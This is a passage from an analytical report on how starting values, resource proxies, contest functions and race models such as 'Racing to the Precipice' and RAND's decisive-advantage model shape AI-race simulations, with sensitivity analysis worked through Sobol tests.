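Four of Dean's five values fall inside the later intervals. His value for Anthropic is 72 percent above the later median. This difference would matter most in a game, because it puts Anthropic at 78 percent of OpenAI's compute instead of 54 percent. Much of his figure comes from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that he thought Amazon had recently provided. That cluster would equal about 262,000 H100-equivalents, more than the later median for all of Anthropic's compute, so many of those chips were probably not yet running.

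The starting value for China shows why it helps to record how each value was derived. Dean estimates that China had 14 percent of the world's 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and devoted 20 percent of that to AGI, or about 3 percent of the world total. Later in the same document, Dean starts the projection to 2027 from a share of 2 percent and says that China had been devoting 40 percent of its compute to AGI. A modeller could therefore start China's AGI effort with 170,000 H100-equivalents (using the 2 percent share), 255,000 (using the 3 percent share) or 476,000 (using 40 percent of China's compute).

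Later exercises can reuse such values. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the compute of world regions up to 2031, draws heavily on the AI 2027 forecast, so similar numbers in the two are not independent evidence.

### Asking experts and language models

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for numbers nobody has published. For DeepSeek's compute, each expert could give a central estimate, a 90% interval and the evidence for both. Ghiberdic and Zoe L think expert opinions would probably make their own starting values more accurate and realistic.

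The review of Intelligence Rising used a procedure that would also work for numerical estimates. Someone who had not facilitated the games led the sessions, and each of the three facilitators wrote down answers alone, using notes only from their own games, before comparing them with the others. Writing first stops the most confident person from setting everyone else's answer. The answers still weren't fully independent, because the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years. Experts on AI chips have the same problem, since most of them read the same few estimates.

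Suppose three experts put DeepSeek's compute at 30,000, 100,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The ordinary average is 177,000, which mostly reflects the highest answer. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 106,000 and treats an answer four times too high the same as one four times too low. Either average loses the experts' disagreement, so to keep it the program can pick one expert at random for each run and draw the starting value from that expert's interval.

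Dean's forecast gives some idea of how accurate an expert can be. His estimates of developers' compute differed from the later medians by 1 to 72 percent, and his projection of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 was 10 percent below the later figure of 20 million. These are good results for a field with so little disclosure, but they come from one forecaster who built a detailed model. A panel answering from memory may be less accurate. Valuations can be much harder to get right, as New Constructs' estimate for Anthropic showed.

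There is less evidence about language models as a source of starting values, and the running example provides only weak evidence. The values assigned to DeepSeek poorly predicted how its model would play, though this doesn't show whether they described the company correctly. Ghiberdic and Zoe L also found that newer versions of the same models did better in the game than older ones. If answers about starting values also change between versions, the record should include the model's version and the exact prompt.

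Asking one model the same question a hundred times doesn't replace a panel. The answers may cluster tightly because they come from the same training data, and their spread measures the model's consistency rather than how likely it is to be right. A model may also repeat a published estimate without citing it, and the modeller could mistake it for independent support.

A modeller can test both kinds of adviser before using them by asking each for 90% intervals on about 20 quantities that companies have disclosed, such as the number of chips at Colossus 1 or Anthropic's cash at the end of September 2026. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 18 of the 20 should contain the true number. If only 12 do, the modeller should widen that adviser's other intervals. A language model must be tested without web search, on answers published after its training data ends. Otherwise it could recall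 the answers or look them up, which it can't do for unpublished numbers.

A language model with web search is more useful for finding the filing or announcement that contains a figure. The modeller can then check the document and cite it as the source.

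## How a model's rules turn resource gaps into outcomes

A starting value affects a game only if a rule uses it. Suppose OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, competes against SpaceXAI, with 0.64 million. If the developer with more compute always wins, OpenAI would win even with 0.65 million, so the modeller only needs to know who is ahead. If each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute, OpenAI wins 73 percent of the time, and an error in either estimate changes that probability. If the winner depends only on who has the better researchers, the modeller doesn't need to measure compute.

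### Two formulas for winning a contest

A contest function is a formula that turns rivals' resources into their chances of winning. Economists use such formulas to study lawsuits, elections, wars and patent races. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two forms. The ratio form, for a leader with resources A and a rival with resources B, is:

leader's chance = A^m ÷ (A^m + B^m)

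The exponent m determines how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a leader with three times its rival's resources has odds of three to one. If m is 0.5, the leader needs nine times as much for the same odds.

| Lead | Example | Leader's chance, exponent 0.5 | Leader's chance, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Anthropic over OpenAI in gross revenue | 52% | 55% |
| 6.7 times | Roughly the US over China in existing compute | 72% | 87% |
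| 21 times | The US over China in new compute for 2026, at 8 bits | 82% | 95% |
| 49 times | The same chips, at 4 bits | 88% | 98% |

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit performance more than doubles the American lead, but raises the leader's chance of winning by only 3 to 5 percentage points. At the 21-fold lead, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 raises that chance by 13 points. The switch in units matters more if the simulation is about upsets, because with an exponent of 1 it cuts the weaker side's chance from 4.5 percent to 2 percent.

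*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes how the exponent can be interpreted as a measure of noise. As the exponent approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which resources don't matter, and as it approaches infinity, the side with more resources always wins. With an exponent of 4, a side with 1.2 times its rival's resources has a 67 percent chance of winning. Researchers can estimate exponents for contests that happen often, such as elections, but there is no record of completed races to AGI, so a modeller can't look up the right value. Gan, for example, chose the strength of the contest to match a published scenario.

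The difference form uses the gap between the two amounts:

leader's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

Here k determines how decisive the gap is. If two actors have 60 and 40 points and k is 0.04, the leader has a 69 percent chance of winning. Doubling both actors' resources raises that chance to 83 percent, and doubling them again raises it to 96 percent. The ratio form with an exponent of 1 gives 60 percent in all three cases. Leading developers' compute grows about fourfold a year, so applying the difference form directly to H100-equivalents would soon make the leader almost certain to win, even if every developer's compute grew at the same rate.

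Jia and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the modeller takes logarithms first. Logarithmic scores in the difference form can therefore give the same chances as H100-equivalents in the ratio form. Using logarithmic scores in the ratio form changes the result, and OpenAI's 75 and SpaceXAI's 60 would give OpenAI a 56 percent chance instead of 73 percent.

The forms also differ when an actor commits nothing. In the ratio form, that actor is certain to lose to any rival that commits something. If neither side spends anything, each has an even chance, and either could raise its chance to 100 percent by spending one dollar. Mutual restraint is therefore never stable without outside enforcement. In the difference form, one dollar buys a tiny advantage. Hirshleifer shows that with k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither gains by starting to spend. If the prize is worth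 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends 66 and the second spends nothing but still has a 7 percent chance of winning.

A simulation that tests whether developers can agree to stop racing could therefore show them failing simply because its designer chose the ratio form. Hirshleifer suggests the ratio form for open battles in which both sides have full information, and the difference form for conflicts where the loser has a refuge or the winner gets tired or distracted. A home market that a government protects from foreign AI companies might be such a refuge.

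The number of actors also affects the outcome. Suppose the United States has 20 units of compute and China has 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the United States has an 82 percent chance of winning as a single actor. If four American developers have 5 units each, the chance that one of them wins is 90 percent. With an exponent of 1, the American chance is 95 percent either way, because each actor's chance is then proportional to its compute.

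All these formulas guarantee a winner. A modeller can allow for a game in which nobody reaches AGI by adding a constant to the denominator of the ratio formula, as some economists do for patent races.

### Races in which rivals choose how much safety to skip

In race models, rivals respond to the gap between them, so a lead can affect how dangerous the race is as well as who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

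If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead:

winner's safety = lead over second place ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would then have almost a 20 percent chance of success, while losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could overtake it only by abandoning safety completely. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. It would be 90 percent with a lead of 0.1, and 40 percent with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5.

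An error in the size of the lead would never change the winner in this model, but it could change the risk a great deal. The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
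| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A simulation's designer therefore has to decide whether players can see one another's starting values. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information can reduce risk as well as increase it, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and have more reason to race when they learn they are close.

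Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory. A contest function illustrates why. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning safely. One could skip safety work, which would make it 10 percent stronger but give it a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won. With an exponent of 1, skipping raises its chance of winning to 52 percent but lowers its chance of winning safely to 47 percent. With an exponent of 4, skipping raises its chance of winning to 59 percent and its chance of winning safely to 53 percent. A modeller who raises the exponent to make resources count for more may therefore also make players more likely to skip safety work.

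A larger gap does not always make a race calmer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. That restraint can fail when hostility is high and the lagging state is more capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if its rival gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In a simulation with this rule, one reasonable estimate of the gap could produce a pact and another could produce a race.

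### From compute to months of lead

Many simulations need a measure of capability, and a convenient one is how many months one actor is ahead. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which Barnett (2025) calls algorithmic progress. Multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms gives effective compute. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the conversion is:

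months of lead = 12 × ln(ratio of effective compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold.

| Lead in compute | Months ahead, compute growth only | Months ahead, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 | 1 |
| 6.7 times | 16 | 9 |
| 16 times | 24 | 13 |
| 21 times | 26 | 15 |
| 49 times | 34 | 19 |

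Leaving out algorithmic progress makes every lead almost twice as long. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit performance hardly affected the chance of winning in the ratio form, but it adds about four months to the lead when algorithmic progress is included. Those months could be decisive if a rule gives the leader a fixed period for safety work before its rival catches up. The last two rows are only illustrations because their leads cover just new chips.

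Measured gaps are shorter than most of these. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fourfold gap in effective compute, much less than the 16-fold American advantage in training compute that IFP assumes.

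This is partly because one good model needs only a small share of a country's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can still train a competitive model, but it has fewer left for experiments and customers. It can also concentrate its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, a lead of two to three months by the formula above.

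Copying can shorten the gap further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute might compete:

- **Inventing better methods.** This probably doesn't favour the smaller developer, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the leaders can pay more for talent.
- **Reproducing the leaders' methods.** Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can copy smaller developers too, especially those that publish their models.
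- **Training on the leaders' outputs.** This method, which people often call distillation, probably reduces the compute needed by several times, though not by ten.

The evidence on distillation is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because other improvements contributed to it. Distilled models get worse as they get smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9 percent.

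A modeller can include copying by dividing the compute gap by the estimated saving. For the 16-fold advantage, at 12-fold growth:

| Saving from copying | Remaining gap | Months of lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 |
| 2 times | 8 times | 10 |
| 4 times | 4 times | 7 |
| 8 times | 2 times | 3 |

The row for a fourfold saving matches the average lag that Epoch AI measured, but this is weak support for that figure because "several times" could also mean two or eight. The calculation also assumes a rival can copy a model as soon as it exists, but the rival must wait until it can use the model, then spend perhaps three more months on its own training run. If leaders keep their best models private, copying becomes harder and a comparison of public models understates the lead.

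The rules should also define a lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader reached the laggard's present level and how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. If the leader has 12 times as much effective compute, and its compute grows 12-fold a year while the laggard's grows sixfold, the leader reached the laggard's present level 12 months ago, but the laggard will need almost 17 months to reach the leader's. Published gaps usually give the first figure, but a rule about catching up should use the second.

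### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A lead may also grow or shrink because of its own effects. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies competing after AGI arrives. In this model, an economy has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until the other economy can no longer catch up through ordinary policy or competition.

The model tracks gaps in technology (how good each side's AI is), deployment (how widely it is in use) and hardware, and in some versions a gap in other capital. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a twofold lead is a gap of 0.69 and a 100-fold lead is 4.61. Each year they change as follows:

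- **Technology gap:** head start + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap
- **Deployment gap:** head start + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × any excess over the hardware gap
- **Hardware gap:** head start + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because AI can't run without chips. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and usable deployment gaps. Investment adjusts to higher productivity immediately with fast capital, but takes years with slow capital.

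Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. A λ of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The other Greek letters describe how one gap widens another. The leader's AI improves with wider use (β), better AI spreads faster (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology feedback, λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research; forecasts of AI speeding up AI research |
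| Deployment feedback, λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware feedback, λh | About −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centers |
| Learning from deployment, β | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Deployment from better technology, ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Hardware bottleneck, τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Hardware investment from income, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
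| Productivity of AI compared with a human | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and greater efficiency |
| Capital depreciation | 7 to 12% a year | National accounts |
| Head start in each of the three gaps | 0 to 1 a year | No precedent |

The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Sytsma drew every value uniformly at random from its range and followed each run for 20 years. The 4,000 runs included 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed.

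| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges, under 100-fold | Reaches a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
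| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

With fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap from 45.8 to 62.0 percent. The share that converges stays near 20 percent, with differences small enough to be chance in 500 runs. Divergence does not always mean dominance, since in the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

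### Why a longer head start doesn't change which runs diverge

In a linear system, feedbacks determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the starting gap only determines its size at a given time. If a single gap has a feedback of −0.2, any lead shrinks, however large it was. With a feedback of +0.2, any lead grows, but a smaller one takes longer to reach 100-fold:

| Starting lead | Starting gap | Years to a 100-fold lead |
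|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.50 | 11 |
| 11% | 0.10 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 23 |

The last lead follows the same rule as the others but misses the 20-year limit. A longer head start moves runs from the "under 100-fold" column to the "100-fold" column in the same way.

When there are several gaps, the lead can grow even if each gap would shrink on its own. When hardware is plentiful and technology feedback is negative, this happens if β × ρ exceeds λx × λz. Suppose both λ values are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the economies converge. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the economies diverge, because better AI brings wider use, which improves the AI further. When hardware is scarce, income can produce a similar loop by paying for more chips.

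The convergent share also stays steady partly because of how Sytsma classified the runs. The classification applied stability conditions to each run's feedbacks, and those conditions do not include the length of the head start. That length can affect the classification only by changing whether hardware is scarce.

### How much of the result comes from the sampled range?

The range for technology feedback runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of it is positive. A positive value is enough to make a run diverge. After the head start, the only other force on the technology gap is learning from deployment, which adds to the leader's advantage, so nothing in the model can offset positive feedback. At least 62.5 percent of runs should diverge whatever the other values are.

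About 79 percent of all runs diverged, so positive technology feedback accounts for roughly four fifths of the divergence. It accounts for an even larger share of the extreme outcomes. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had positive technology feedback. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the loop between technology and deployment.

The objection is therefore correct about the percentages. Sytsma chose wide ranges to avoid strong assumptions, but drawing evenly from a range is itself an assumption about what is likely. A rough correction is possible. About 78 percent of runs with positive technology feedback reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Keeping those rates but changing how often the feedback is positive gives:

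| Chance that technology feedback is positive | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 0% | 5% |

The upper end of the range, 0.50, is based on guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the upper end would be 0.21 and 41 percent of the range would be positive.

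Dominance could still be likely despite this objection, because AI may well speed up its own development. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that a lead can reinforce itself without that speedup. Sytsma does not present the percentages as forecasts, and a simulation should not use them as probabilities.

The model's policy results also depend on whether there is positive technology feedback. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength package of controls on chips, supply chains and hardware investment prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 percent of cases without the feedback, but in only 6.2 percent of cases with it. The 67.5 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries prevented the gap in just 14.5 percent of cases without the feedback and 0.6 percent with it. Acting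 earlier generally helped more.

The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that both sides can deploy it without accidents. A larger lead therefore only brings dominance sooner, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race model it also lets the winner be more careful. A simulation that covers both effects needs separate rules for economic growth and safety.

If a modeller entered American leads of 6.7, 21 or 49 times as the starting hardware gap, the logarithmic gaps would be 1.9, 3.0 and 3.9. With fixed feedbacks and hardware either scarce or plentiful throughout, the choice of lead could affect how soon one side becomes dominant but not whether the gap grows. Sytsma notes, however, that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a growing gap could level off at a large size. If developers instead left the race whenever a rival had 30 times their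 compute, a 49-fold lead would end the game in the first turn, but a 21-fold lead would keep both sides in it.

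## Testing whether the choice of proxy changes the result

If two reasonable proxies lead to the same result, a modeller doesn't have to choose between them. If they lead to different results, readers need to know that the conclusion depends on the choice. A modeller can find out in four steps:

1. List the defensible proxies for each resource before running anything.
2. Rerun the simulation with each proxy, keeping everything else the same, including scheduled events and random draws.
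3. Record what changes in the ranking of the actors and in the outcome that the study is about, such as who wins or whether an agreement holds.
4. Find out which input accounts for most of the variation, and improve that estimate first.

The list should come first because a modeller who has already seen the results may keep the proxies that gave the expected answer.

An imperfect proxy can be defensible, but the modeller should know how it goes wrong. *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* (Knox, Lucas and Cho, 2022) describes three ways a proxy can differ from the concept it stands for. It can miss part of the concept, contain random noise, or pick up other factors. H100-equivalents, for example, leave out memory. Rounding a power figure to the nearest 0.1 GW adds noise. Cloud spending also reflects prices, so a developer that pays less per chip seems to have less compute than it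 does. Drawing values from a range can represent noise, but it doesn't remove an error that always favours the same actor. The list of proxies should therefore include ones with different faults.

Knox and colleagues also find that researchers with imperfect proxies can often establish whether an effect exists and in which direction, but generally can't measure its size accurately. Simulations probably have the same limitation. A finding that a larger lead makes a race safer is more likely to hold under a different proxy than a finding that it adds four months.

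### Anthropic's compute at 42, 68 or 74 percent of OpenAI's

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 42 percent of OpenAI's compute measured by cloud spending over the year, 68 percent measured by H100-equivalents and 74 percent measured by power. The figures differ partly because Anthropic added capacity late in the year and rents cheaper chips. Suppose a modeller enters each figure in turn as Anthropic's compute in the running simulation, with OpenAI's compute set to 100 and no other developers. Each company has 50 points of capital, 50 of influence and an alignment score of 70, which counts for half of the overall score.

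| Proxy | Anthropic's compute | OpenAI's lead in compute | OpenAI's lead in formula score | OpenAI's lead in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending | 42 | 2.4 times | 1.42 times | 1.17 times |
| H100-equivalents | 68 | 1.5 times | 1.19 times | 1.09 times |
| Power | 74 | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 1.07 times |

If the simulation's twofold threshold for a dominant win applied to compute alone, OpenAI would be dominant by cloud spending but not by the other two proxies. The three-part score removes the disagreement. With Anthropic's compute at 42, the formula scores are:

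- OpenAI: 0.34 × 100 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.33 × 50 = 67.0
- Anthropic: 0.34 × 42 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.33 × 50 = 47.3

Capital and influence give each company 33 points, which reduces the effect of the compute gap on their relative scores. Anthropic's compute would have to fall below 1.5 percent of OpenAI's before OpenAI's formula score was twice as high. With the alignment scores included, OpenAI couldn't reach twice Anthropic's score even if Anthropic had no compute. This helps explain why Ghiberdic and Zoe L saw no dominant wins. Changing the compute proxy doesn't change the result, but only because compute has little effect on the test for dominance.

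Other rules in the same game are much more sensitive to the choice of proxy. Market income is influence times compute, so with equal influence OpenAI earns 2.4 times as much as Anthropic if compute is measured by cloud spending, and 1.4 times as much if it is measured by power. Suppose OpenAI's income is worth 10 points of capital a year and neither company spends anything. After three years, the ratio of OpenAI's formula score to Anthropic's rises from 1.42 to 1.5 using cloud spending, and from 1.15 to 1.17 using power. The difference between the two proxies' results therefore grows during play, and would grow faster if the companies spent the money on chips.

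Adding Google DeepMind changes the test again. DeepMind was the runner-up, with 91 percent of OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents, so OpenAI would not be dominant even on compute alone. DeepMind also has no comparable cloud bill. A modeller who prefers cloud spending would have to use another proxy for DeepMind, and part of the measured gap between the companies would then come from using different proxies.

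A modeller who swaps proxies still needs to draw starting values from a range. If the modeller draws both companies' compute independently from Epoch AI's intervals, the 90% interval for Anthropic's compute is 43 to 108 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI has more than twice as much compute as Anthropic in about 13 percent of draws, so uncertainty within a single proxy can also move the result across the threshold. The true range is narrower, because some errors affect both companies in the same direction.

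### Weights in a score are not importance

In 2008, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on composite indicators, which are scores that combine several measurements, such as the formula score in the running example. According to the handbook, the weights in a formula that adds its parts together are exchange rates between those parts. With weights of 0.34 for compute and 0.33 for capital, losing 10 points of compute lowers the score as much as losing 10.3 points of capital. The weights don't show how much each resource contributes to the differences between actors, because that also depends on how widely the actors' values are spread.

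The five American developers' compute has a standard deviation of 23 points when measured as a percentage of the largest, but only 5 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose capital and influence each have a standard deviation of 20 and all three resources vary independently. Compute then accounts for 41 percent of the variance in the formula score on the percentage scale and less than 4 percent on the logarithmic scale, although its weight is 0.34 in both cases. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee that the resources matter equally, so a modeller who wants them to should check each resource's share of the variance.

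Adding also lets a large amount of one resource make up for a lack of another. Multiplying limits this:

multiplied score = compute^0.34 × capital^0.33 × influence^0.33

| Developer | Compute | Capital | Influence | Added score | Multiplied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 64 | 44 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A is ahead if the formula adds the resources, but B is ahead if it multiplies them. The choice also changes players' incentives. Under addition, A gains about 3 points from 10 more points of any resource. Under multiplication, 10 more points of influence raise A's score by 26 percent, while 10 more points of compute raise it by less than 4 percent. A language model given the formula and playing as A may therefore lobby when the formula multiplies and buy chips when it adds.

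Multiplying compute, capital and influence doesn't make the score much more sensitive to compute, except when a value is zero. If the two companies had equal capital and influence, OpenAI would need 7.7 times Anthropic's compute to have twice Anthropic's multiplied score.

The better formula depends on whether the resources can replace one another. When chips are for sale, money can buy them, which supports adding the two. If export controls stop a developer from buying chips, its money can't make up for the shortage, and multiplying is more realistic. A modeller who is unsure should test both formulas as well as the different proxies.

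### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to change one input, keep the others at their usual values and record the result. Epoch AI's check on the share of Trainium2 chips in Anthropic's power is an example. This kind of test is easy to explain and takes few runs. A game with 10 uncertain inputs, each tested at a low and a high value, needs 21.

Varying one input at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In Epoch AI's formula, raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by about 134,000 H100-equivalents if Anthropic had 1 GW of power, but by about 254,000 if it had 1.9 GW. A test that keeps power at 1.4 GW can't show this difference.

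Interactions between proxy choices matter most when the result is which actor wins rather than a quantity. The table below compares the formula scores of Anthropic and OpenAI for every combination of three compute proxies and four capital proxies. The scores give both companies equal influence and express compute and capital as percentages of the higher of the two companies' figures. The capital figures are from 2026, later than the compute figures, and both companies had more compute by then, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't establish which company was ahead.

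| Capital proxy | Compute by cloud spending | Compute by H100-equivalents | Compute by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | OpenAI by 5 points | Anthropic by 3 | Anthropic by 5 |
| Quarterly revenue | OpenAI by 6 | Anthropic by 3 | Anthropic by 5 |
| Latest share sale | Anthropic by 10 | Anthropic by 19 | Anthropic by 21 |
| Yearly compute spending | OpenAI by 34 | OpenAI by 25 | OpenAI by 23 |

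Changing one proxy at a time can miss cases where the choice of proxy changes who leads. If a modeller starts from H100-equivalents and the latest share sale, Anthropic leads whichever compute proxy is used. If the modeller starts from valuation or revenue instead of the share sale, changing the compute proxy changes the leader. The first test covers only six of the 12 combinations and misses the four that would show this effect, which measure capital by valuation or revenue and compute by cloud spending or power.

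### Sobol tests

A variance-based test changes all the inputs together and then divides the variation in the results among them. The usual version takes its name from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. It gives two numbers for each input:

- **First-order index:** the share of the variance that the input explains by itself
- **Total index:** the same share plus every interaction that involves the input

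We treat the 12 combinations as equally likely and score the result as 1 when Anthropic leads and 0 when OpenAI leads. Anthropic leads in seven, so the total variance is 7/12 × 5/12, or about 0.243.

The next step is to average the results for each proxy. Anthropic leads in 25 percent of combinations with cloud spending, 75 percent with H100-equivalents and 75 percent with power. The variance of these three averages is 0.056, so compute's first-order index is 0.056 ÷ 0.243, or 23 percent. The averages for the four capital proxies are 67, 67, 100 and 0 percent, and their variance of 0.132 gives capital a first-order index of 54 percent. The remaining 23 percent of the variance comes from the interaction between compute and capital.

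| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Compute proxy | 23% | 46% |
| Capital proxy | 54% | 77% |

The total indices add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction. Compute's total index is twice its first-order index, which suggests that its effect depends heavily on the capital proxy.

The answer also depends on whether the modeller studies the leader or the gap in points. For the gap, capital accounts for 92 percent of the variance and compute for 8 percent. The two don't interact because the formula adds them. Capital matters more by either measure, but a modeller who looked only at points could wrongly conclude that the compute proxy is unimportant.

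The list of proxies matters even more. The latest share sale is a weak proxy for capital because OpenAI had completed only the first stage of its sale, and compute spending is weak because it uses up capital. Removing both leaves only valuation and revenue. The choice of compute proxy then determines the leader in every case, and its share of the variance rises from 23 to 100 percent. Sobol tests can't identify a weak proxy, so they give it the same weight as a strong one unless the modeller assigns it a lower probability.

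These tests also need many runs when a game has many inputs. A standard method takes 12,000 runs for 10 inputs and 1,000 random samples, which is easy for an equation model but usually too expensive for a game played by language models. The simple version of the method assumes that the inputs vary independently, so the modeller should enter an error that several inputs share, such as the installation lag, as a single input.

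A sensitivity test may show that the choice of proxy affects the result much less than one of the simulation's rules does. In the RAND model of economic dominance, for example, the result depends far more on whether having a technology gap makes the gap grow further than on the length of the leader's head start.

### Checking a proxy against past outcomes

Sensitivity tests show whether proxies disagree, but not which one is right. If there have been enough past contests, researchers can check which proxy predicts the winners. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) did this for military power in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. The standard measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, which compares two states' scores on the national capability index. They found that it was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or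 use force against each other.

Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement for the index from the same underlying data. Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* lists the Correlates of War project's records of national capabilities and disputes among its sources. They filled gaps in the records several times with different plausible values, then trained a combination of machine-learning models on the completed data. The models learned from past disputes how each of the index's six quantities relates to the outcome, rather than averaging the quantities. Carroll and Kenkel used the combined model to predict how a dispute between any two states would end.

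The new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, was about ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes. The ratio was hardly better than guessing, so the new score could still fail to predict many disputes. Both measures use the same data, so the improvement came from how the researchers combined the six quantities, and better data on steel or soldiers would not have fixed the ratio.

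The new measure also changed conclusions about war. Carroll and Kenkel used it to repeat a 2008 study of power and bargaining and found, contrary to the original, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has much more power than its rival. When they repeated 18 other studies that used power as a background variable, the new measure usually fitted the data better, including data not used to fit the statistical models.

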